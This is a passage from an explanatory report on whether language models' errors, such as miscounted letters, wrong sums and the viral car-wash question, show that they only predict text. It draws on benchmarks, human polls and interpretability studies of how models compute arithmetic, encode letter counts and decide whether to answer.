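Scores this close to 100% can hide a difference, so the researchers made two tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with *i*, o1-preview sorted them better in alphabetical order than in reverse. With less probable sentences, it also did better on the common shift of 13 than on a shift of 12, which is rare on the web. It formed both kinds of acronym almost perfectly, but used far more reasoning tokens on the rare kind.

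McCoy and colleagues concluded that reasoning training reduces the influence of probability but may not remove it. Their approach would predict this, since o1 had presumably learned from both text prediction and rewards for correct answers. A defender of the stochastic parrots view can fairly point out that a model trained to reason still showed signs of its training in text prediction. But a model that decodes almost half of the word salads correctly is doing much more than choosing a likely sentence.

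### Familiar problems with one decisive change

Another kind of test changes a familiar problem so that the usual answer is wrong. Unlike in the kiwi problem, the model should change its answer here. If it gives the usual one, it has probably matched the question to the familiar version.

McCoy and colleagues describe a systematic test of this kind by Wu and colleagues (2023). The programming language Python counts positions in a list from zero. Wu and colleagues asked models to work out what programs would do if Python counted from one instead. Across a range of such tasks, models consistently did worse under the changed rule than the usual one. Habit is probably the cause, and ambiguity is unlikely because the instructions state the rule. Habit also affects people, for example when they drive in a country where traffic keeps to the other side of the road.

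Viral questions are weaker evidence than systematic tests. People share the questions that models get wrong and ignore the ones they get right, so a famous failure does not show how often models fail. In one question that circulated in early 2026, someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. People would normally walk that distance, but the car has to be at the car wash.

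The software company Opper put this question to 53 models, which had to choose between "walk" and "drive" and could give their reasoning. According to the tester's summary, felix089's *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, only 11 chose "drive". The tester then asked every model ten more times, and only five were consistently right. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were never right.

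Many people objected that humans would fail too, so Opper had 10,000 people answer the same question with the same two options. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 71.5% said "drive". That is about as good as GPT-5 and better than 48 of the 53 models.

This human control changes how much the error proves. If 28.5% of people choose "walk", and one assumes that these people understand what a car wash is, then a model's wrong answer can multiply the odds that it lacks understanding by at most 1/0.285, or about 3.5. That is some evidence, but much less than the absurdity of the answer suggests. (Some of the 10,000 may also have clicked without reading carefully, as people do in online surveys.)

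Contamination cannot explain why models failed a new question. Ambiguity might explain some of the failures, because the question omits the car's location, and the car could already be at the car wash. Users who tried the question found that the answer could change if they added that the car was at home or used a different reasoning setting, though these were only single trials. The most likely explanation is distraction, because the question looks like many others about short distances and omits the important fact.

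Opper's experiment measures how reliably each model answers one question. Measuring how often models miss unstated facts in general would take many such questions, along with similar ones in which walking is the right answer. The car-wash question is also becoming less useful as a test because later models may have been trained on web pages that give the answer, as with "strawberry".

### Sensitivity in the models of 2026

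Changing the names and numbers in a school math problem now makes little difference to how well the strongest models solve it. This was already almost true of GPT-4o in 2024, without reasoning training, so reasoning training does not explain all of the improvement. In August 2026, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* reported tests that applied seven kinds of change to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic, increasing each change step by step. The stronger models mostly handled changes to format and wording.

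*From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) tested three small open models, with four to eight billion parameters, and all of them still did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions and 79.6% after training that concentrated on the logical relations in a problem.

Extra relevant steps have also become less of a problem. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 88.0% when two relevant clauses were added, while o1-preview's rose slightly, from 92.7% to 94.0%. (Much longer procedures still cause errors, for reasons that have more to do with the number of steps than with wording.)

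Irrelevant clauses lowered o1-preview's score by 15 points and GPT-4o's by 32. Reasoning training may not explain the whole difference, since the two models differ in other ways too. The improvement seems to have continued. In the August 2026 tests, GPT-4o-mini was the only model whose performance collapsed when the problems included irrelevant material. But that material may have been less misleading than the clauses about inflation and donations, so the results don't show that stronger models are immune.

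The influence of text probability on accuracy is harder to assess. It was still large in o1-preview, released in September 2024, but later reasoning models may be much less affected. Models can also avoid the problem by using tools, since a program that shifts letters is just as accurate on jumbled words as on ordinary sentences.

Familiar-looking questions with an unstated catch still caused errors in 2026. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a separate poll of 35 models that included GPT-5.4 Mini, 22 models chose to walk to the car wash and 12 chose to drive. GPT-5.4 Mini explained that walking 50 meters would be simpler and quicker than getting into the car, starting it and parking. That advice is sensible for almost any other errand, but here the car has to be at the car wash.

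## What happens inside a model when it errs

Behavioral tests don't show how a model arrives at an answer. If a model completes "36 + 59 =" with 95, it may have memorized the sum, guessed a plausible number or worked it out. Similarly, a model that miscounts the letters in a word may lack information about its spelling or may have that information and fail to use it. The difference matters for the argument from errors, whose second premise is that models err because they predict text from patterns of form.

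Anyone who has a model's parameters can record every number the network computes on the way to an answer. They can also change some of those numbers and run the rest of the computation. Working out what the numbers represent is the hard part.

### How researchers look inside

Probing is the simplest method. Researchers run a model on many inputs, record its activations (the numbers that each layer passes to the next), and use them to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input. If the probe succeeds on inputs it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about that property, though the model may not use it.

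Tracing goes further by mapping which parts of the network influence which others. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The team therefore trained a substitute network to imitate part of the model with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognizable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. They could then chart which features strengthened or weakened others for a given prompt.

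Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the chart, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favor "Austin". Haiku also used a shortcut that skipped the intermediate step.

The chart describes the substitute network, so the researchers had to check it by changing the model itself. They suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorized a sentence about Dallas would not be expected to name California's capital. Interventions like this are the best evidence in the field because they show that a component affects the answer, which probes and charts alone can't establish.

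### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum by combining something near 36 with something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path uses only the last digits. A feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 makes results ending in 5 more likely. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer.

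Neither path gives the exact answer on its own. If the rough estimate were off by more than five, the answer would probably have the right last digit but the wrong tens digit.

The feature for 6 + 9 also responds in text that contains no plus sign. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the next entry had to end in 5, and in a list of academic references, where it helped Haiku predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

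The team also asked Haiku how it had gotten 95. Haiku replied that it had added the 6 and the 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The tracing showed no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data and learned to do them by a separate process. The explanation fits the stochastic parrots view much better than the sum does, because it is what people usually write in reply to that question and describes nothing that happened in the network. However, the team had asked for a one-word answer, so Haiku could not write out the carrying first. A model that writes out the carrying before it answers may well rely on it.

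### Many small rules, or numbers on a dial

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They did not fine-tune the pretrained models on arithmetic, so their results show what ordinary training on text can produce.

In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to produce most of the model's correct arithmetic answers. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules, which they call heuristics. For "226 − 68", one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond because the first number is even. Each adds a little to the score of the right answer, 158, and together such neurons usually give the right answer the highest score.

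To test this, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems the rule covers, and fell less on other problems. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized sums.

The researchers also looked at why the model gets some sums wrong. On average, the sums it got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, which counts against the explanation that too few rules applied. But those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. Wrong sums therefore seem to come from the same process as right ones, with slightly too little combined support for the right answer.

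Other researchers started from how models represent numbers. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found that a model first approximates the size of a sum and then settles its exact remainder after division by 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave a fuller account for GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In their description, a model represents a number a by its size and by its position on four dials, which have T = 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. The position on each dial takes two numbers:

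cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T)

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Each step on the ten-step dial is 36 degrees, so the number 36 sits at 216 degrees (six steps) and 59 at 324 degrees (nine steps). The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus 180 degrees, or five steps, so the last digit of the sum is 5.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this description by patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. They gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, inserted its activations for the right one, and measured how far the score of the right answer rose. Then they inserted various simplified versions of those activations:

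| What they inserted | Rise in score, addition | Rise in score, multiplication by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own activations | 8.34 | 7.86 |
| Size and four dials | 7.21 | 5.16 |
| Four dials only | 6.83 | 4.85 |
| General-purpose summary in nine numbers | 6.13 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial curve | 3.09 | 4.84 |

Size and dials together produce 86% of the full effect for addition. A general-purpose summary does better than they do for multiplication by 1.5, so the model must also represent numbers in some way that the dials don't capture.

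A two-step dial may also explain why one small Qwen model usually got the parity of its wrong digits right in multiplication.

### Computation or pattern matching

There is a good case for calling all this pattern matching. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the input and favors certain outputs, and the researchers found nothing that resembles carrying. The method children learn works for numbers of any length, but these rules fail on some short sums. GPT-J got 80.5% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's 10,000 addition problems right, though all the numbers being added were below 100. Nikankin and colleagues contrast the rules with a genuine algorithm for this reason.

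This is arguably computation, because the parts combine into answers that none of them contains. The feature for 6 + 9 contributes to 95 in one context and to 1995 in another. Such features can also supply intermediate results. Given (4 + 5) × 3, Haiku's features for 4 + 5 favor the answer 9 by default, but other features detect that a multiplication follows, and the model answers 27. People also add by memorizing the one-digit table and reusing it in longer problems.

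The disagreement is partly about what to call the same mechanism and partly factual. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a single procedure that works on circular representations of numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic patterns as only one part of a larger collection of rules. Both results may depend on the models reading several digits as one token, and a model that reads one digit at a time could add differently.

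On either reading, the models don't simply recall whole sums, and they don't choose a number by how often it follows similar text. So a wrong sum doesn't show that a model did no calculation.

### Letter counts in models that answer wrongly

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models that miscount letters still encode the correct count internally. They tested 12 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with two to nine billion parameters, half of them instruction-tuned. The prompts were unfinished sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and they took the most probable next token as the answer, so the models could not reason in writing first. The correct answers were split evenly among 1, 2 and 3.

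Most models scored close to chance, which was 33%. The Gemma and Qwen base models nearly always gave the same number, typically 1, while the Llama base models spread their answers almost evenly. Yet probes that read the activations at the last token of the word recovered the correct count from most layers with more than 80% accuracy. They did so for words they had not seen in training, and even when the model's own answer was wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy was lower at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer.

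To find where the count is lost, Datta and colleagues took about 100 wrongly answered prompts per model and converted the activations at each layer into next-token probabilities, as if the network ended there. The gap in probability between the model's answer and the right answer grew most in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, two parts of the final layer added about 17 percentage points to the gap. The researchers interpret this as suppression of a correct answer.

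This evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The sample contained only wrong answers, so the gap had to be positive by the end. The gap would also widen in the last layers if the model settled on "1" there and had never favored the right count.

The causal test was patching. The researchers took a prompt, changed its word or letter, and copied activations from the original run into the altered one, one component at a time. They then calculated

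share restored = (patched − altered) / (original − altered)

where each term is the score of the original's right answer minus the average score of its two main rivals. If the original gives 2, the altered prompt 0 and the patched one 0.1, the component restores 5% of the difference. Copying attention components (the parts that move information between tokens) had mostly weak effects, under 5% and scattered over many layers, so no single one seems to carry the count to the answer. One component in Qwen2.5-3B's final layer had a negative effect of 10% to 15%, which supports the idea of suppression. A more direct test would be to disable the suspected components and see whether the right count comes out.

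Another doubt is that a probe may have learned to add up spelling information that the model itself never adds up, because Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter on thousands of words labeled with the correct count.

If the finding holds, models sometimes give a wrong count even though they represent the right one internally. Such errors would be failures of performance rather than competence, and so poor evidence that the model lacked information about the word. Datta and colleagues also suggest that larger models have the same problem, but they tested none above nine billion parameters, and GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training, counts letters far better than the models they tested.

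### Familiar names and false answers

Even a model that has a way of avoiding hallucinations can produce them. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat formatting, and it continued with "Pickleball". The model has no information about Batkin, so it guessed, as a text predictor should. When they asked about his sport in a chat, Haiku replied that it could find no record of him.

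The tracing suggests how post-training produced this difference. Any chat question activates a group of "can't answer" features in Haiku by default, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. Michael Jordan's name triggers this suppression, which lets Haiku answer "basketball", but the "can't answer" features stay active for Batkin's name.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by activating the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, and Haiku named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words that suggested uncertainty. Ferrando and colleagues had earlier found features for known and unknown names and shown that these features affect whether a model treats a question as answerable.

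A model can give a false answer when it has learned a name but not the fact in question. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that other people wrote. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly, the model declined to answer. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the paper's authors, it declined without any intervention. This mechanism might be another reason made-up references in print tend to name prolific authors.

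The account is incomplete. Activating the unknown-name features did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity to have interesting effects.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice between answering and declining in ten models from five families, with three to 14 billion parameters. They used questions that have no answer, or whose answer is missing from the supplied text, and compared them with answerable ones. Just before the model writes its first token, they calculated

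margin = score of the best token that begins an answer − score of the best token that begins a refusal

A positive margin means that the model will probably answer, and the margin's sign matched the model's behavior 97.6% of the time. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which made the answering token about 26 times as probable as the declining one.

The margin was lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones in every model, so the models did process the two differently. It was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to about 5% of each model's components. These components pushed toward an answer through the first 80% of the layers, whether the model ended up answering or declining. Those that promote declining mostly acted later, often too weakly to reverse the result.

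Moderately amplifying the components that promote declining reduced unsupported answers from 30% to 20%, but models then declined more answerable questions. Even a thousandfold amplification did not eliminate unsupported answers. Surprisingly, disabling the components that promote answering mostly turned refusals into answers. Nguyen and colleagues think these components also carry much of the information that separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so "promoting answers" describes their role only roughly.

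A small classifier using the same components was correct 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the models' own margins. The approach also improved decisions in two larger models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B. The models therefore contain useful information that their answers do not reflect.

This result is related to Anthropic's finding but does not replicate it. Haiku declines by default and familiarity suppresses that default, whereas in these models the push toward answering comes first. The difference could be due to the models, the methods or the questions, since a question can be unanswerable even when every name in it is familiar.

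It is also unclear whether such signals track truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge. It distinguishes associated falsehoods, which draw on what the model associates with the subject, from unassociated ones, which do not. Models trained to decline questions that produced unassociated falsehoods declined only 28% of those that produced associated ones. Training on questions that produced associated falsehoods raised this to just 33%. Haiku's answer about Karpathy looks like an associated falsehood, since he does work on deep learning. A model can therefore have a fairly good signal for unfamiliar subjects and still state falsehoods about familiar ones without any internal sign of error.

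### How much of a model these studies cover

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the charts they published come from those successes. Even these charts capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They show that a mechanism operates on certain prompts, but not how common it is. They also treat the movement of information between tokens as fixed, so they miss any mechanism that depends on how the model directs that movement.

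Haiku was two years old by late 2026, and the largest open model in the studies above has 70 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-3. According to Neuronpedia, a website for research on model internals, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organizations have replicated and extended the tracing work. Anthropic publicly released tools for this work and acknowledged that understanding of how models work lags far behind progress in their capabilities.

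### Which claims about text prediction survive

The findings contradict the popular claim that language models only repeat their training data. They also contradict Bender's statement that a model learns only which letters and punctuation are likely to come next, if she meant it to describe what is inside the network. Haiku has features for approximate size and for Texas, and many of its features respond to the same content in English, French and Chinese.

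The model also sometimes looks ahead when choosing words. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were active before it began the second line, and changing them changed how the line ended. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half the poems they examined.

In other cases, "stitching together" is an accurate description. The same team gave Haiku a puzzle in which the first letters of four words spelled "bomb". The model worked out each letter separately and wrote the word, with no internal sign that it had combined the letters beforehand. It did not recognize that the request was dangerous until it had begun to answer.

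"Text prediction" is still a correct description of pretraining. GPT-J developed its dial-like representations of numbers because they helped it predict text, and a defender of the stochastic parrots view can say that they serve no other purpose. But on that reading, calling the model a text predictor no longer implies that it can't calculate.

These methods provide little evidence for or against the claim that models work "without any reference to meaning", because they examine only the network, and meaning in Bender and Koller's sense also involves something outside it. A feature that responds to Michael Jordan's name shows that the model treats the name as familiar. A chart of the network's internal connections can't show whether the feature refers to the man, because that depends on what connects the feature to him.

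## What failures and successes show about understanding

Errors support the stochastic parrots view only if text prediction causes them, a system that understood the material would not make them, and they persist as models improve.

The premise about causes has the best support. GPT-4 decoded ciphers less accurately when the answer was improbable text, as researchers had predicted from how it was trained, and the reversal curse follows from which words a model learns to predict. The premise that errors last is true of only some errors. Models still invent references when they answer from memory, but they have handled sums like three plus five since 2020.

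The premise about understanding is the weakest, because people fail some of the same tasks. Most people can't multiply two four-digit numbers instantly, and more than a quarter of the people in Opper's poll chose to walk to the car wash. A few errors do look like a lack of understanding, such as subtracting five kiwis because they are small, or GPT-5 Chat's supposed check of its letter count, which verified nothing. But nobody has established what causes those errors. When researchers do know an error's cause, as with the reversal curse, it usually has little to do with meaning.

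### How much one error is worth

An error supports the stochastic parrots view only to the extent that the view makes the error more likely than rival accounts do. The main rival account is usually that the model understands some of the material but has limits, such as a poor memory for rare facts or a tendency to use every number in a problem.

Suppose a model that only recombines forms would subtract the small kiwis 90% of the time, and a model that grasps the problem but is easily distracted would do so 60% of the time. These are invented numbers, chosen to show the method. The error then multiplies the odds that the model only recombines forms by

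0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

Someone who started at 50% should move to 60%, which is weak support for such a silly-looking mistake. The same two numbers also fix what a correct answer is worth:

| Result | Probability if the model only recombines forms | Probability if it understands but is easily distracted | Odds multiplied by | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts the small kiwis | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
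| Answers correctly | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 20% |

A correct answer moves the estimate much further than an error does, because an error is also fairly likely under the rival account. With a more confident prediction of failure, an error supports the view only slightly more, while a correct answer counts against it much more. If the view gave an error a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.9, an error would multiply the odds by 1.65, but a correct answer would divide them by 40. A critic who says that models were bound to fail a question therefore has to become much less confident in the view when a model answers it correctly, provided the success is real.

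Additional errors provide less evidence when they share a cause. Five independent errors of this kind would multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. But errors on five kiwi problems that all use the same distraction are not independent, and together they may provide little more evidence than one error.

Most of the disagreement is over the 0.6. If understanding means never falling for a distraction, the number might be 0.01, and a single error would multiply the odds against understanding by 90. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for comparing machines with an idealized person. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* defines it as scoring nonhuman performance "against an inflated conception of human competence". Opper's poll avoided this by measuring what people actually answer.

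### Fair tests of people and machines

The usual reply to the argument from errors is that a failure may reflect limits on performance rather than a lack of competence. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone made this case for machines in general, using examples mostly from image recognition.

He models his approach on research on infants and animals. Babies drop their favorite toys, but this may be because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't expect objects to fall. When psychologists put on a puppet show for infants, the infants stared longer at an object floating in midair than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised.

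Removing an obstacle can also strengthen the evidence that a failure comes from a lack of competence. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, which might be due to their vocal tracts, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

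Firestone recommends three ways to compare people and machines fairly: giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each. In one of his examples, an image-recognition network that could only choose from a fixed list of labels labeled a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle". When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from a few of the same labels, the people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. Other differences remained in fair tests. Nine networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial, and Firestone concluded that this difference was deep.

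Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, applied the distinction between competence and performance to language models. They object that researchers routinely check whether a model got the right answer for a bad reason but rarely check whether it got a wrong answer despite having the ability being tested. They describe several obstacles that can cause this.

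A model can fail a test because the test requires more than the ability it is supposed to measure. Hu and Frank (2024) asked models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was the better sentence. They also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The models often did better on this comparison, since answering a question about grammar takes more than being sensitive to grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case with false-belief tests, where the model has to predict what someone who is mistaken about a situation will think or do. A base model may fail because it can't answer in the required format, yet still give the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one.

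A model can also answer wrongly because it has done too little computation. One experimental network can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars "but had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". The same model, given the same question, favored "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

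Finally, one process inside a network can interfere with another. Small transformers trained on a kind of addition developed a general procedure for it, but memorized answers kept causing errors on new problems until later in training.

Studies also often test people and models under unequal conditions. A 2022 study found that people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in deeply nested sentences. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had only the sentences. When he put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

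*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks why researchers discount people's errors as mere performance but count a model's errors against its competence. Researchers could make the comparison fair by discounting some of the models' errors too, or by no longer discounting people's, since the gap between human competence and performance may be smaller than linguists typically assume. These two approaches could lead to quite different conclusions about what people and models understand.

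### Abilities that disappear under small changes

Critics reasonably reply that an ability that vanishes under small changes explains very little. In 2023, Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person on several kinds of new analogy problem, including letter puzzles. For example, if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become? (The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is MNQ.) Lewis and Mitchell then repeated the letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

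Webb and colleagues replied that the models failed because a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models do badly without tools. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible. They add that people also have to keep track of positions, but can look back at the shuffled alphabet while they do it.

A critic can argue that keeping track of positions is part of solving the puzzle. Whether counting is an obstacle or part of the ability depends on how one defines the ability, and someone who chooses the definition after seeing the results can interpret any result as evidence for or against it.

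The distinction between competence and performance is useful in studying people because it lets researchers make predictions they can test. If English speakers stumble over a sentence with three nested clauses because their memory is limited, they should do better with a pencil and plenty of time, and they do. A claim that some obstacle is hiding a model's ability needs to pass the same kind of test, in which someone removes the obstacle and sees whether the ability appears.

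Some of these errors disappear under different conditions. GPT-3 reversed facts almost perfectly when they were in its prompt, and models can multiply longer numbers when they write out their steps. But solved examples that ignored irrelevant clauses did not help Llama 3 8B avoid the kiwi error. For that model, the failure looks more like Nim's failure with grammar than the infants' errors with dropped toys.

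Millière and Rathkopf also offer a test based on a model's internal workings. A failure is a performance failure if its cause lies outside the parts that produce the model's successes. By this standard, the wrong sums that Nikankin and colleagues studied in Llama 3 8B probably count against its competence, because they came from the same collection of small rules as the right ones. Letter-counting errors might be performance failures, if Datta and colleagues are right that the last layers suppress a correct count.

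Helping a model can change which ability a test measures. Spelling a word out makes its letters easier to identify but leaves the counting to the model. If the model writes a Python program to count them, a correct answer shows that it can write the program rather than count the letters itself.

### Do models have to do it the human way?

A model may also succeed by a method that no person would use. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that such a method can't be real competence, which they criticize. They judge a method by whether it is general and flexible. By that standard, a general procedure for addition would be competence even if it looked strange, but a giant table of memorized sums would not, because it can't be used for a sum that isn't in the table.

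This is a sensible standard, but the best-studied models fall between meeting it and failing it. The methods of addition researchers have found inside them are more than tables of answers, but they are not fully general, since GPT-J failed on about a fifth of the sums in its test. Competence at addition may be a matter of degree, and if so, a yes-or-no question about understanding is badly posed for this sort of task.

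### Right answers need the same scrutiny

A model can perform well without competence, much like a student who cheats on an exam. It may have memorized the answer, trained on the many pages that discuss a famous question, or used a tool that did the work. By the odds formula, a success like correctly counting the r's in "strawberry" then provides as little evidence about understanding as a failure that everyone shares.

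*Performance and Competence* summarizes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that if a person can do one intellectually demanding thing, we can usually assume they can do many others. We can't assume this about a machine, because its success may not come from any general ability.

Brooks directs this argument against people who are too impressed by what chatbots can do, but it applies equally to people who read too much into chatbots' errors. An adult who could not count the letters in "strawberry" would probably struggle with most written work. The same error predicts much less about a language model. GPT-4o made this mistake but got most letter-counting questions right, so it did not predict general failure even at counting letters, let alone at unrelated tasks.

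### Mathematics and the remixing account

Success in mathematics should be hard to explain if models only stitch linguistic forms together. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that models now reason as well as human experts or better in contest and research mathematics, and presents this as evidence against the idea that their abilities are brittle.

Such claims need an outside check before they count as evidence, because a developer's announcement may leave out failed attempts and a proof can look convincing but be wrong. The best evidence would be a previously unpublished result, with a proof read by independent mathematicians or verified by a program such as Lean, which checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. That would rule out both a copied proof and one that only looks correct.

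The remixing account could still explain a success like this if the model tried enough combinations and the checker discarded the bad ones. Some arithmetic shows how far that goes. Take a proof of 30 steps in which ten continuations look plausible at each step and only one works. Choosing at random succeeds once in 10³⁰ attempts. At a million attempts per second, that would take about 30 quadrillion years. Now suppose that the model picks the right continuation 90% of the time. The chance of a complete proof becomes

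0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%

so a couple of dozen attempts should be enough. Real proofs are messier, since there are usually several ways to reach a result, but the point survives. A filter can rescue a good generator and can't rescue a random one.

So the explanation has to come from the probabilities, which must reflect which steps are valid in a proof that nobody has written. One can still describe that as combining forms according to "probabilistic information about how they combine", as the 2021 definition puts it, but the definition's word "haphazardly" is much harder to defend.

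The claim about meaning is easier to defend. A computer can check a formal proof without using the meanings of its symbols, so a defender of Bender and Koller's argument can say that proofs, like sums, may require only form. If so, failed proofs are not evidence about meaning either.

Meaning matters in one part of the work, translating the problem into a formal statement. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended theorem. If people chose the problem and wrote the statement, they supplied the link between the symbols and their subject. If a model translated the problem correctly by itself, that success would be more direct evidence about what Bender and Koller say a model can't learn.

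### Who is moving the goalposts?

Defenders of language models often accuse critics of moving the goalposts. The famous examples have changed, from three plus five to the r's in "strawberry", then the b's in "blueberry", then the car wash. But different people came up with these questions, so the changes don't show that any one critic changed position. Critics also sometimes need a new example because the answer to the old one is widely available online.

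A critic can fairly replace one example with another if the new one tests the same ability and the critic would have accepted a correct answer to it as evidence of understanding. Templates like those behind GSM-Symbolic come close to meeting these conditions because they can generate many new problems of a specified kind. Viral questions fall short because people chose them after seeing a model fail.

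People can also move the goalposts less visibly, by keeping the phrase "stochastic parrot" but changing the claim they use it to make. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* says the phrase sustains a "conflationary alliance", Andrew Critch's term for groups that seem to agree because they use one expression for different ideas. When evidence refutes one claim, people can switch to another without noticing.

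The stochastic parrots view has mostly lost the predictions that a test could refute. In 2020, Bender and Koller offered a definition of meaning together with concrete predictions of failure. By 2026, Bender and Inie were arguing that even flawless performance would not make a system intelligent. This is not simply a retreat, because the definition was already in the 2020 paper.

People who believe models understand language also make their view untestable when they call every failure temporary. Progress in arithmetic gives that view some support, but GPT-5.1 invented legal citations more often than a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash still showed the reversal curse on newly learned facts. The claim that the next model will fix a failure is a prediction only if it comes with a date and a test. Blaming every failure on performance rather than competence also makes the view untestable.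 Crediting a model with arithmetic once it can call a calculator changes the question from what the network can do to what the product can do.

It is possible to revise the scope of the stochastic parrots claim openly. *on flocks*, a post on Salvaggio's website, says its writer is "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for agentic systems, in which software runs models repeatedly and lets them use tools, and prefers to call these "stochastic flocks." Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the 2021 paper, has likewise said that whole AI systems, as opposed to the language models inside them, are not stochastic parrots, according to a comment by the writer of the LessWrong post. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) goes further, saying the phrase described early text predictors that are nothing like today's models. These positions differ on how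 much of the original claim still holds, but each states which systems it covers.

### Which versions can a test refute?

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* separates seven claims that people make with the phrase "stochastic parrots". The names in the table come from the post, but the last column is this report's assessment of what evidence could matter.

| Version | Claim | What would count against it |
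|---|---|---|
| Markovian | Output follows from how often symbols follow one another in the training data | Internal processing that such frequencies can't explain |
| Unreasoning | The model lacks the internal operations that make up reasoning | Finding those operations, if the critic says what they are |
| Optimization-artifact | Apparent reasoning is a brittle pattern left by training | Success that holds up in unfamiliar conditions |
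| Frozen-knowledge | The model can't revise its beliefs, because its parameters are fixed | Correct use of new information in a prompt, if that counts as revising |
| Social-normative | Nobody can hold the model answerable for its claims, so it isn't a genuine reasoner | Nothing about its abilities |
| Teleological | The model has no goals of its own, and reasoning requires them | Persistent goal-directed behavior, if that counts as having goals |
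| Spiritual | The model lacks consciousness, a soul or something else beyond computation | Nothing about its abilities |

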